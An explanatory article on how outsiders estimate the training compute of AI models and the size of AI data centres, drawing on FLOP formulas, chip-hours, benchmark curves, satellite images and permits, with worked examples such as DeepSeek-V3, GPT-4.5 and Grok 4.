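# Estimating AI training compute and cluster size from public data, and how reliable mandatory reports of training runs would be

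## Training compute, cluster size and what companies disclose

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train an AI model. Forecasters of AI progress track both training compute and the size of the computer clusters used, because models have tended to improve as developers spent more on both. Companies rarely publish either figure, so outsiders estimate them from research papers, chip makers' accounts, building permits and satellite images. Some laws now attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a threshold.

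### The stages of training

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets the weights by repeatedly exposing the model to data and adjusting them (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A training run is one continuous or planned sequence of this computation. The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of weights and how much data passes through them.

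Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Post-training is all the training after that. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives better reasoning and refusal of malicious requests as examples of what post-training is for. The usual methods are fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Once the weights are final, people use the model, and the computation that produces its answers is called inference. Reinforcement learning also requires inference, because the model has to produce attempts to be scored, so training and inference overlap.

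A few years ago, it made little difference whether a count of training compute included post-training. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model, and they advised regulators to count only pre-training. That advice is now out of date. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to both stages and, extrapolating to larger budgets, predicts that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the total. Companies may not follow this prediction, but it gives them a reason to shift compute towards post-training as budgets grow.

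A figure for training compute means little unless readers know what it includes. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database of models, includes pre-training in the total, along with the training of any earlier model used as a component. It lists fine-tuning in a separate column.

No rule of this kind covers the experiments that come before the final run, which account for most of the spending on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on research computing with the cost of the final runs of their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and unreleased models.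 Final runs' share of the computation performed is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

### Work done and speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. A count of FLOP measures work done, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast a chip or group of chips works. The abbreviations are easy to mix up. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. It performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

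No real training run gets that much out of a chip. Processors wait for data to arrive from memory or from each other, and utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips. Denain and Wu assume less for reinforcement learning, because so much of it consists of inference, which uses chips less efficiently than training does. With utilization included, the basic calculation is a multiplication:

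training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilization × time (seconds)

ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020, makes a convenient example. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work that one Nvidia V100 chip would do in 2,500 days, however many chips in fact shared it. The V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s and a day has 86,400 seconds. With utilization at 0.3, Epoch AI gets

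2,500 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Of those inputs OpenAI supplied only the chip-days. The utilization is Epoch's assumption, and at 0.5 the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22.

Epoch also had to assume the number format, which is how many bits represent each number. Shorter formats are faster but less precise, and developers have moved towards them as chips have added support. Nvidia's H100, the industry's yardstick chip, has a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and about half that with 16-bit numbers. Assuming the wrong format for an H100 run therefore puts the estimate off by a factor of two, in addition to any other errors.

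The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit for adding up fleets of different chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot work in 8-bit, Epoch uses 16-bit speed.

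The unit is convenient but a little crude, because it ignores memory and how quickly chips pass data to one another, both of which matter a great deal for inference. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

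### Chips, clusters, data centres, owners and users

When people say how much compute a company "has", they may mean quite different quantities. A campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, illustrates the differences.

The campus uses Amazon's Trainium2, a processor specialized for AI. Epoch AI estimated that it held about 700,000 of these chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e. The campus is a data centre, which Epoch AI defines as one or more buildings near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km) that contain AI hardware and share a hardware owner or facility operator. Amazon owns the chips, and Anthropic is widely reported to use them. They therefore belong in both Amazon's total of chips owned and Anthropic's total of chips used, so adding the two totals counts them twice.

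A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can all work on one job. The buildings of a data centre may not be networked this way, so a site with a million chips might hold one cluster or several. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) uses the word more broadly, for any large group of AI chips on one continuous campus, and only some of those groups have the fast links that a demanding training run needs. A photograph of roofs and cooling equipment is therefore much better evidence of a data centre's size than of the largest job it could run.

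Which site is largest also depends on the unit. In Epoch's data for late 2026, New Carlisle ranks first in the world by IT power (the electrical power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads), at 1,037 megawatts, but third by computing capacity, at 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has less IT power (946 megawatts) but more capacity (1,112,000 H100e), because New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips do less calculation per watt than the recent Nvidia chips at Colossus 2.

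The most damaging mistake is probably to confuse the compute a company owns with the compute it uses. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the compute they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the company that owns them, so a reader who looked only at ownership would mistake these two leading developers for minor ones. The same reader would overestimate the compute available to Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, which gets only what remains of Google's enormous fleet after Google rents part of it out and uses part for search and advertising.

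Google does not disclose how it divides its chips, which makes estimates of DeepMind's chip use less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that use at 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The interval for SpaceXAI, which mostly used chips it owned, is narrower, at 551,000 to 700,000.

Even the number of chips a developer uses is a poor guide to the size of a training run. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and over that year it divided its computing roughly evenly between inference and research. If final runs still took a tenth of research spending, as in 2024, about a twentieth of OpenAI's computing went into the final training of released models.

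### Why forecasters count compute, and what the count leaves out

The case for tracking compute rests on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well the model predicts its data. Better prediction has tended to bring broader ability. Heim and Koessler also point out that developers can calculate compute easily and estimate it before training begins, and that it rises in proportion to the cost of the computing. No test of a model's ability has all of these advantages. When they wrote, training compute had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010. Forecasters can use that rate to examine how long money, chips and electricity will sustain the growth.

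But Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and capability can improve without more of it. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with less compute, so a fixed threshold of, say, 10^25 FLOP marks a more capable model each year. Studies that Heim and Koessler cite found that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason longer about each question at inference, which doesn't change the training compute figure.

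Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is harder to account for. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has said MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude in this way. The compute used to train the teacher is counted in the teacher's total, if it is counted at all, so the student's total looks low for what the student can do.

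A compute estimate describes the inputs to training. It provides some evidence of a model's capability, but measuring capability requires testing the model.

### Where the numbers come from

Epoch AI compiles most public estimates into free databases. Its database of models has more than 3,500 entries going back to 1950, though for some of them too little is public to estimate compute. Other Epoch AI databases cover data centres, chip sales, chip owners and chip users.

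The best sources on a single model are the developer's research paper and the model card, a short document published with the model that describes it. Information about buildings comes from satellite images, permits and company announcements. Chip totals come largely from chip sellers' earnings reports, supplemented by industry analysts and the press. Epoch AI also keeps a database of chip imports based on customs and production records. Stock market listings are a newer source. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Z.ai because both companies had to disclose their research computing costs when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

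Leaks fill some of the remaining gaps, but they need more care. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. The memo calls for caution because OpenAI was describing a competitor to people it wanted money from. Press reports of cloud spending suggest a smaller share, with Anthropic's 2025 bill at about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, growth late in the year, or an error in the memo could explain the difference. Epoch kept the memo's figure and put a wide margin of error around it.

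How much outsiders have to rely on such limited information depends mainly on whether the developer releases the model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, and its developer has usually also published the amount of training data. Those two numbers are enough to calculate pre-training compute. Closed developers, who keep the weights and sell access, usually publish neither. Disclosure can also vary between models from the same company. Few details are public about MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu's estimate of its training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million.

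*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about disclosure, nine of them about compute, and found that training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Stanford CRFM's summary of the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI, that earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones overall, largely because IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Most of the questions aren't about compute, however, so a developer can score 30 and still publish the two numbers needed for the calculation.

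Companies can also stop disclosing compute. AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute for the 2024 index but gave no figure in 2025. The average score fell from 58 to 40 between those editions, but the index team had rewritten the questions and made several harder, so the lower average is weaker evidence that companies withdrew information than AI21's missing figure is.

OpenAI is the only leading closed developer that has published its computing capacity over time. Measuring capacity by electrical power, it reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. These figures cover everything the company runs, including ChatGPT's answers and failed experiments, so they can't be used to work out how much computing went into any one model.

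## Estimating the training compute of one model

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI enters the figure in its database unchanged. If the developer has instead described the model and its data, Epoch's researchers calculate how many operations training must have taken. Failing that, they estimate compute from the chips and the training time, which usually means guessing the chips' utilization. When a developer publishes none of this, the model's scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, allow a rougher estimate.

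### Counting operations

A language model mostly multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP for a forward pass, in which it processes a token and predicts the next one.

Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the model should change to make a better prediction. For each layer of the model, this means working out two things: how the error depends on the layer's weights, and how it depends on the numbers that came into the layer from the one before. Each takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs about 4N FLOP per token. Adding the two passes gives 6N, and for D tokens of training data

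training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

If the developer goes through the same data twice, D counts every token twice.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in December 2024, is a good test case because its developer published so much about it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data. Only the active parameters do any work on a given token, so N is 37 billion:

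6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using the total number of parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. It would also wrongly put the model above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. It counts multiplications by weights, but attention also multiplies the representations of tokens by one another. These extra multiplications account for more of the total as texts get longer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives a fuller count for sequences of 4,096 tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, the fuller count is about 250 billion FLOP per token, 13% more than the 222 billion given by 6N. The difference is 23% for the company's previous model, DeepSeek-V2, but less than 1% for Meta's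 Llama 3.1 405B, in which every parameter is active.

The formula can also overestimate compute. For example, it counts the parameters in a model's embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, even though the model looks these numbers up without doing any arithmetic. This matters mainly for small models. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for a 2017 translation model, the first with the design today's language models share, and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Applying the formula to all 213 million of its parameters gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more, largely because embedding tables account for nearly 30% of the parameters.

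Even a developer with complete records has to choose which operations to count. In DeepSeek-V3, each token attends only to earlier tokens, so nearly half of the full grid of token pairs is never needed, but some engineers count the whole grid. Zhao and colleagues report the training run's speed both ways, as 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip for the needed part and 432 trillion for the full grid. Over all of pre-training, these speeds correspond to about 3.7 × 10^24 and 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The simple formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, so the largest of the three defensible totals is about a quarter above the smallest.

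The calculation above uses only DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data, so it excludes the later stages in which DeepSeek taught the model to handle longer texts and then post-trained it. It would also exclude any work repeated after a failure, though DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier point in the run. Like many developers, DeepSeek saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed, and the calculation leaves out this extra work.

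### Working from hardware and time

The other main method, already used for ImageGPT, multiplies the number of chips by training time, peak speed per chip and utilization. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed in the number formats used here. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training. Context extension (the stage for longer texts) took another 119,000 and post-training only 5,000.

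At the 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s, the pre-training hours could have produced at most

(2.664 × 10^6 hours) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP from the first method is 35% of that, within the typical range of 30–50%. It is 17% of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high.

Here the operation count came first, and the hardware figures served to check it. Outsiders often have only the hardware figures. Someone who knew DeepSeek's chip-hours, but not the size of the model or its data, would have had to assume a utilization and a number format:

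| Number format assumed | 30% utilization | 40% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 5.7 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |

Assuming 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic doubles the estimate, which is a bigger change than varying utilization across its typical range. For V3, the correct format gives the worse estimate. DeepSeek did most of the model's multiplications in 8-bit, so a well-informed estimator might have applied 40% utilization to the 8-bit peak and got 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, over twice the figure from counting operations. An estimator who wrongly assumed 16-bit would have got 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about right.

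Eight-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's theoretical peak speed without doubling the speed of training. Chips still wait for data, and DeepSeek kept some sensitive parts, including attention, in formats with more bits. No single peak describes such a mixed run. Zhao and colleagues give the run's utilization as 39% or 44% of the 16-bit peak, depending on how they count attention. A utilization figure is therefore of little use without the peak it is measured against.

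DeepSeek's published figures agree closely. Zhao and colleagues report a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 54 days, and 2,048 chips running for that long use about 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the total in the technical report. Because all of these figures come from DeepSeek, their agreement makes an arithmetic error unlikely but can't rule out an error in the underlying records.

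*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides an outside check. Its general formulas for training compute predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for all stages. The paper also compares the amount of training data with the Chinchilla rule of thumb, under which the most compute-efficient dataset has about 20 tokens per parameter. For 671 billion parameters, that is 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion actually used.

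The same rule is risky to use for models whose developers don't disclose the amount of training data. Applying it to DeepSeek-V3's active parameters instead of the total gives 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the true figure. Developers also depart from the rule on purpose, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B implies about 39 tokens per parameter, roughly twice what the rule recommends.

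### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

It may not be possible to use either method for closed models. Their developers do publish benchmark scores, though, and models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI used this relationship in a search for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

Its researchers collected scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, two sets of multiple-choice questions, for models whose compute they already knew. For each test, they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat where models get almost everything wrong or almost everything right. In its simplest form the curve is

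score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log C − b))),

where C is training compute, a sets how steep the curve is, and b sets where it rises. Turning the equation round gives the compute that a score implies:

log C = b + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score)).

Each test yields one estimate for the model in question, and the researchers took the median.

The second equation shows why nearly solved tests are poor evidence. A rise in a model's score from 96% to 98% changes the implied value of log C about nine times as much as a rise from 50% to 52%, so a few mislabelled questions could make a large difference to the estimate.

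Algorithmic progress is a harder problem, because a curve fitted to older, less efficient models would give estimates that are too high for newer ones. The researchers therefore used only reference models that were at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. They then tested the method by leaving out models whose compute they knew and estimating it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low. For DeepSeek-V2 it gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V2 is an efficient mixture of experts, so it probably looked like a conventional model trained with much more compute.

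Epoch AI didn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores come partly from long chains of reasoning at inference. It also excluded Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others and whose efficiency would probably have made the estimate too high.

These estimates are unsuitable for studying how compute relates to benchmark scores, because the method already assumes a relationship between the two. If a developer gets an unusually good score from little compute, perhaps by distilling a stronger model, the estimate read from the curve will be the compute typical for that score. The model will then fall on or near the curve in a chart of scores against compute, which hides the efficiency a researcher might want to measure. Adding more such models makes the relationship look tighter without adding any evidence for it. Epoch AI records the estimation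 method for each model so that researchers can exclude these entries.

### How wide the error bands are

Epoch AI gives the entries in its database one of three confidence labels. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, each label has stood for a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten.

| Label | 90% interval | What puts a model there |
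|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3x: a third of the estimate to 3 times the estimate | The developer reported the value or everything needed to calculate it, or the only gap is a small one, such as utilization |
| Likely | ±10x: a tenth to 10 times | The estimate needs an assumption that could change it substantially |
| Speculative | ±31x: about a thirtieth to 31 times | Nearly everything rests on plausible ranges for unreported inputs |

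DeepSeek-V3 meets the conditions for the first label, and its three possible totals differ by far less than the label allows. For the second label, Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for one week on a single V100. The hardware and training time are known exactly, but the paper doesn't give the number format or specify whether training used the chip's specialized circuits for multiplication. Together, these two unknowns could change the estimate by a factor of four. The example for the third label is OpenAI's GPT-4, because the evidence about its hardware and training time is second-hand.

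The labels are fairly coarse, because each one covers a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size together and reflects whichever of the three is least certain. The compute estimate for a model labelled Likely may therefore be better than the label suggests. The labels are also judgements about the quality of the evidence, so a researcher who wants a proper interval for one model has to calculate it from the inputs.

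Even the narrowest band can be too wide to show whether a model close to a legal threshold is above or below it. If an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has the Confident label, the true value could still be 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. It named another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out.

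### GPT-4.5, estimated twice

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its size, training data or hardware. Epoch AI has published two sets of evidence about the model's compute that imply quite different totals.

The earlier figure, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from benchmark scores. The later evidence comes from an analysis of OpenAI's spending, in which Epoch AI estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The ends of each range are the 10th and 90th percentiles. The analysis went from there to dollars and gave no FLOP figure for the model, but the missing step is short. With values near the middle of both ranges, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, the calculation is

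63,000 × 122 × 86,400 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is about four times the benchmark figure. Even the smallest cluster, the shortest run and 30% utilization together give 9.2 × 10^25.

The larger total uses the size of Microsoft's cluster at Goodyear, Arizona, which Epoch AI took from satellite images and a third party's estimate. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 partly elsewhere, the chip count is wrong. The calculation also assumes that every chip in the cluster worked on this run, although a company short of chips might well have used some for experiments. The dates are uncertain too. The run "likely" began in May 2024 and ended in September, and any long interruption in those months would lower the total.

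OpenAI hasn't disclosed the number format either. If the run used 8-bit arithmetic and still achieved 40% of the higher 8-bit peak, the total would double to 5.3 × 10^26. DeepSeek's experience suggests that the gain from 8-bit would be much smaller, so the 16-bit calculation is probably more accurate.

Post-training makes little difference in this case. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most language models received about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. For GPT-4.5, it gives illustrative round figures of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. Even if post-training were ten times as large, it would add only about a tenth to the total, much less than the uncertainty about the number of chips.

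The fourfold gap is within the error range that Epoch's own tests found for the benchmark method, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other. But GPT-4.5 was newer than most of the reference models and presumably more efficient, which should have made the benchmark estimate too high, yet it was the lower of the two. One possible explanation is that GPT-4.5 was outside the method's range. The largest model in the published tests of the method's accuracy had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and nobody knew how far beyond that the curves would hold. Another is that OpenAI used fewer chips, or used them less efficiently, than the hardware calculation assumes.

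The hardware evidence seems stronger, mainly because its assumptions are about things outsiders can partly observe. Epoch's researchers appear to agree. They based the spending analysis on the cluster and the dates because they had more evidence about those than about FLOP. In a note to the September 2025 article, Epoch AI also expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, at around $500 million. That is hard to reconcile with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, because a run of that size would cost about $90 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization.

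The choice also matters for estimates of later models. The article's main argument is that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. It gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5 and bases the argument on OpenAI's situation. New reinforcement learning methods had made post-training far more productive, so OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. Applying the same methods at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed. This is plausible, but a smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train, since a developer can train it on more data. The claim is much more likely to be true if GPT-4.5 took 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP than if it took 6.4 × 10^25.

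### When post-training is no longer small

Post-training can use too much compute to leave out of an estimate for a reasoning model. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's first reasoning models, it assumed that their extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the models they were built on. Outsiders knew so little about this training that a thirtyfold range was reasonable.

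Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, shows how much an estimate can depend on post-training compute. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The best public clue about its post-training is a statement xAI made at the launch. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

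xAI didn't say how much compute Grok 3's reinforcement learning used, so the tenfold increase is of little use by itself for estimating Grok 4's total. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Assuming both models received the same pre-training, Grok 4 would have taken 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP if reinforcement learning made up 1% of Grok 3's total, and 8.7 × 10^26 if it made up 10%. Both totals are consistent with what xAI said.

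Estimates of Grok 4's hardware don't resolve the matter. Epoch AI put its training at 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up since. Both this figure and the FLOP estimate rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI warned are often vague. The two figures also don't quite match. Performing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million hours would require the chips to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak. That is above the usual range, and the lower utilization of reinforcement learning should have reduced the average. At 30–50% of the 16-bit peak, the same hours give between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The mismatch would disappear if the FLOP estimate assumed 8-bit arithmetic, because the chips would then need to run at only 29% of their 8-bit peak.

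Epoch AI also estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It calculated both figures from the 246 million hours, so they don't separately confirm the run's size. Any error in the hours would cause a proportional error in both.

Benchmark scores would be a poor basis for estimating a model's training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' more efficient training methods. If they are right, a curve relating benchmark scores to compute, fitted to those competitors' models, would underestimate Grok 4's training compute.

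Developers occasionally release figures that outsiders can compare with their guesses. In December 2026, Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and that many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, noted a clarification that this limit includes post-training. Epoch AI had estimated that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labeled the estimate speculative. It started from a guess about an earlier, smaller Claude model and assumed that Anthropic had scaled up from there.

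Anthropic's statement doesn't cover Opus 4, so it doesn't disprove the estimate. But if most of the stronger models that followed stayed below 10^26, the assumption that each generation needs more compute than the last looks weaker. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26, and those are the models whose compute outsiders would most like to know.

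## Estimating the size of one cluster from buildings, power and permits

The hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 depended on the number of chips in one Arizona cluster, which outsiders had to infer from the building. They can do this because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its data centre database, explains how its researchers use that equipment to estimate a site's IT power, and then use the IT power to estimate the number of chips.

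### Finding a site

Most searches start with a written source such as a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. For example, Epoch's researchers learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Mississippi. After reading that some of the sites were in Madison County, they looked through satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they knew in Indiana. The researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in an Ohio business park.

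From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. All three vary in appearance from place to place. Chinese substations, for example, are often inside a building.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres from images alone, because the buildings are so generic. The Mississippi search is consistent with this, because written reports had already narrowed it to one county. A site that nobody has written about could easily go unnoticed, especially if it is small. Epoch AI thinks sites under 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a significant amount of computing.

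Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres wide, which is enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less, and a recent image that sharp costs hundreds or thousands of dollars.

### What permits and companies add

In the United States, data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup to carry the whole site at its peak. When they do, the generators' total capacity is a fair guide to the site's power. The largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup, so this method is becoming less reliable for them.

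Gas turbines need air permits too, and the applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. They can also appear early. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the developer Crusoe applied to build a 360 MW gas plant in Abilene, Texas, five months before OpenAI announced Stargate, its data centre programme. But the plant's size was a poor guide to the size of the data centre, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now puts at 824 MW of IT power.

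A permit also describes what a company may build, which can differ from what is on the site. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI (now SpaceXAI) had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its first data centre in Memphis, when aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. The company later got approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

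Company statements range from the best evidence available to the worst. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave Abilene's power capacity and number of chips, which no photograph could have shown. But Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The site's schedule also slipped, from opening in the third quarter of 2025 to finishing a first phase in December 2026.

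Images can show that a site has less capacity than claimed. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus 2 appeared to have only 350 MW of cooling, despite claims that the site had reached a gigawatt. The site has since grown to 946 MW of IT power, so the claim was some months early.

### From cooling equipment to IT power

Epoch's main method uses the cooling equipment. Its researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted formulas that predict how much heat a unit can remove from features visible in a photograph, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. They then calculate

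IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The cooling overhead accounts for the extra cooling capacity a site needs because power supplies and lighting produce heat as well as the computers. With an overhead of 1.2, for example, 20 cooling units that could each remove 6 MW of heat would support 100 MW of IT power.

To estimate the power of the whole facility, the researchers multiply IT power by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness. Without better evidence, they use 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. For 100 MW of computing equipment, they would therefore estimate a facility total of 120 MW for a very large cloud company and 140 MW for any other company.

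Published figures often don't make clear whether they mean power for the whole facility or only for IT equipment. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin by late 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, updated in July 2026, projects 2.26 gigawatts by the second quarter of 2028. The first figure is for the facility and the second is for IT equipment. If the ratio of facility power to IT power is between 1.2 and 1.4, the later projection comes to 2.7–3.2 gigawatts for the facility. Most of the apparent cut of about a third may therefore come from the change in what was measured, though the date did slip by about half a year.

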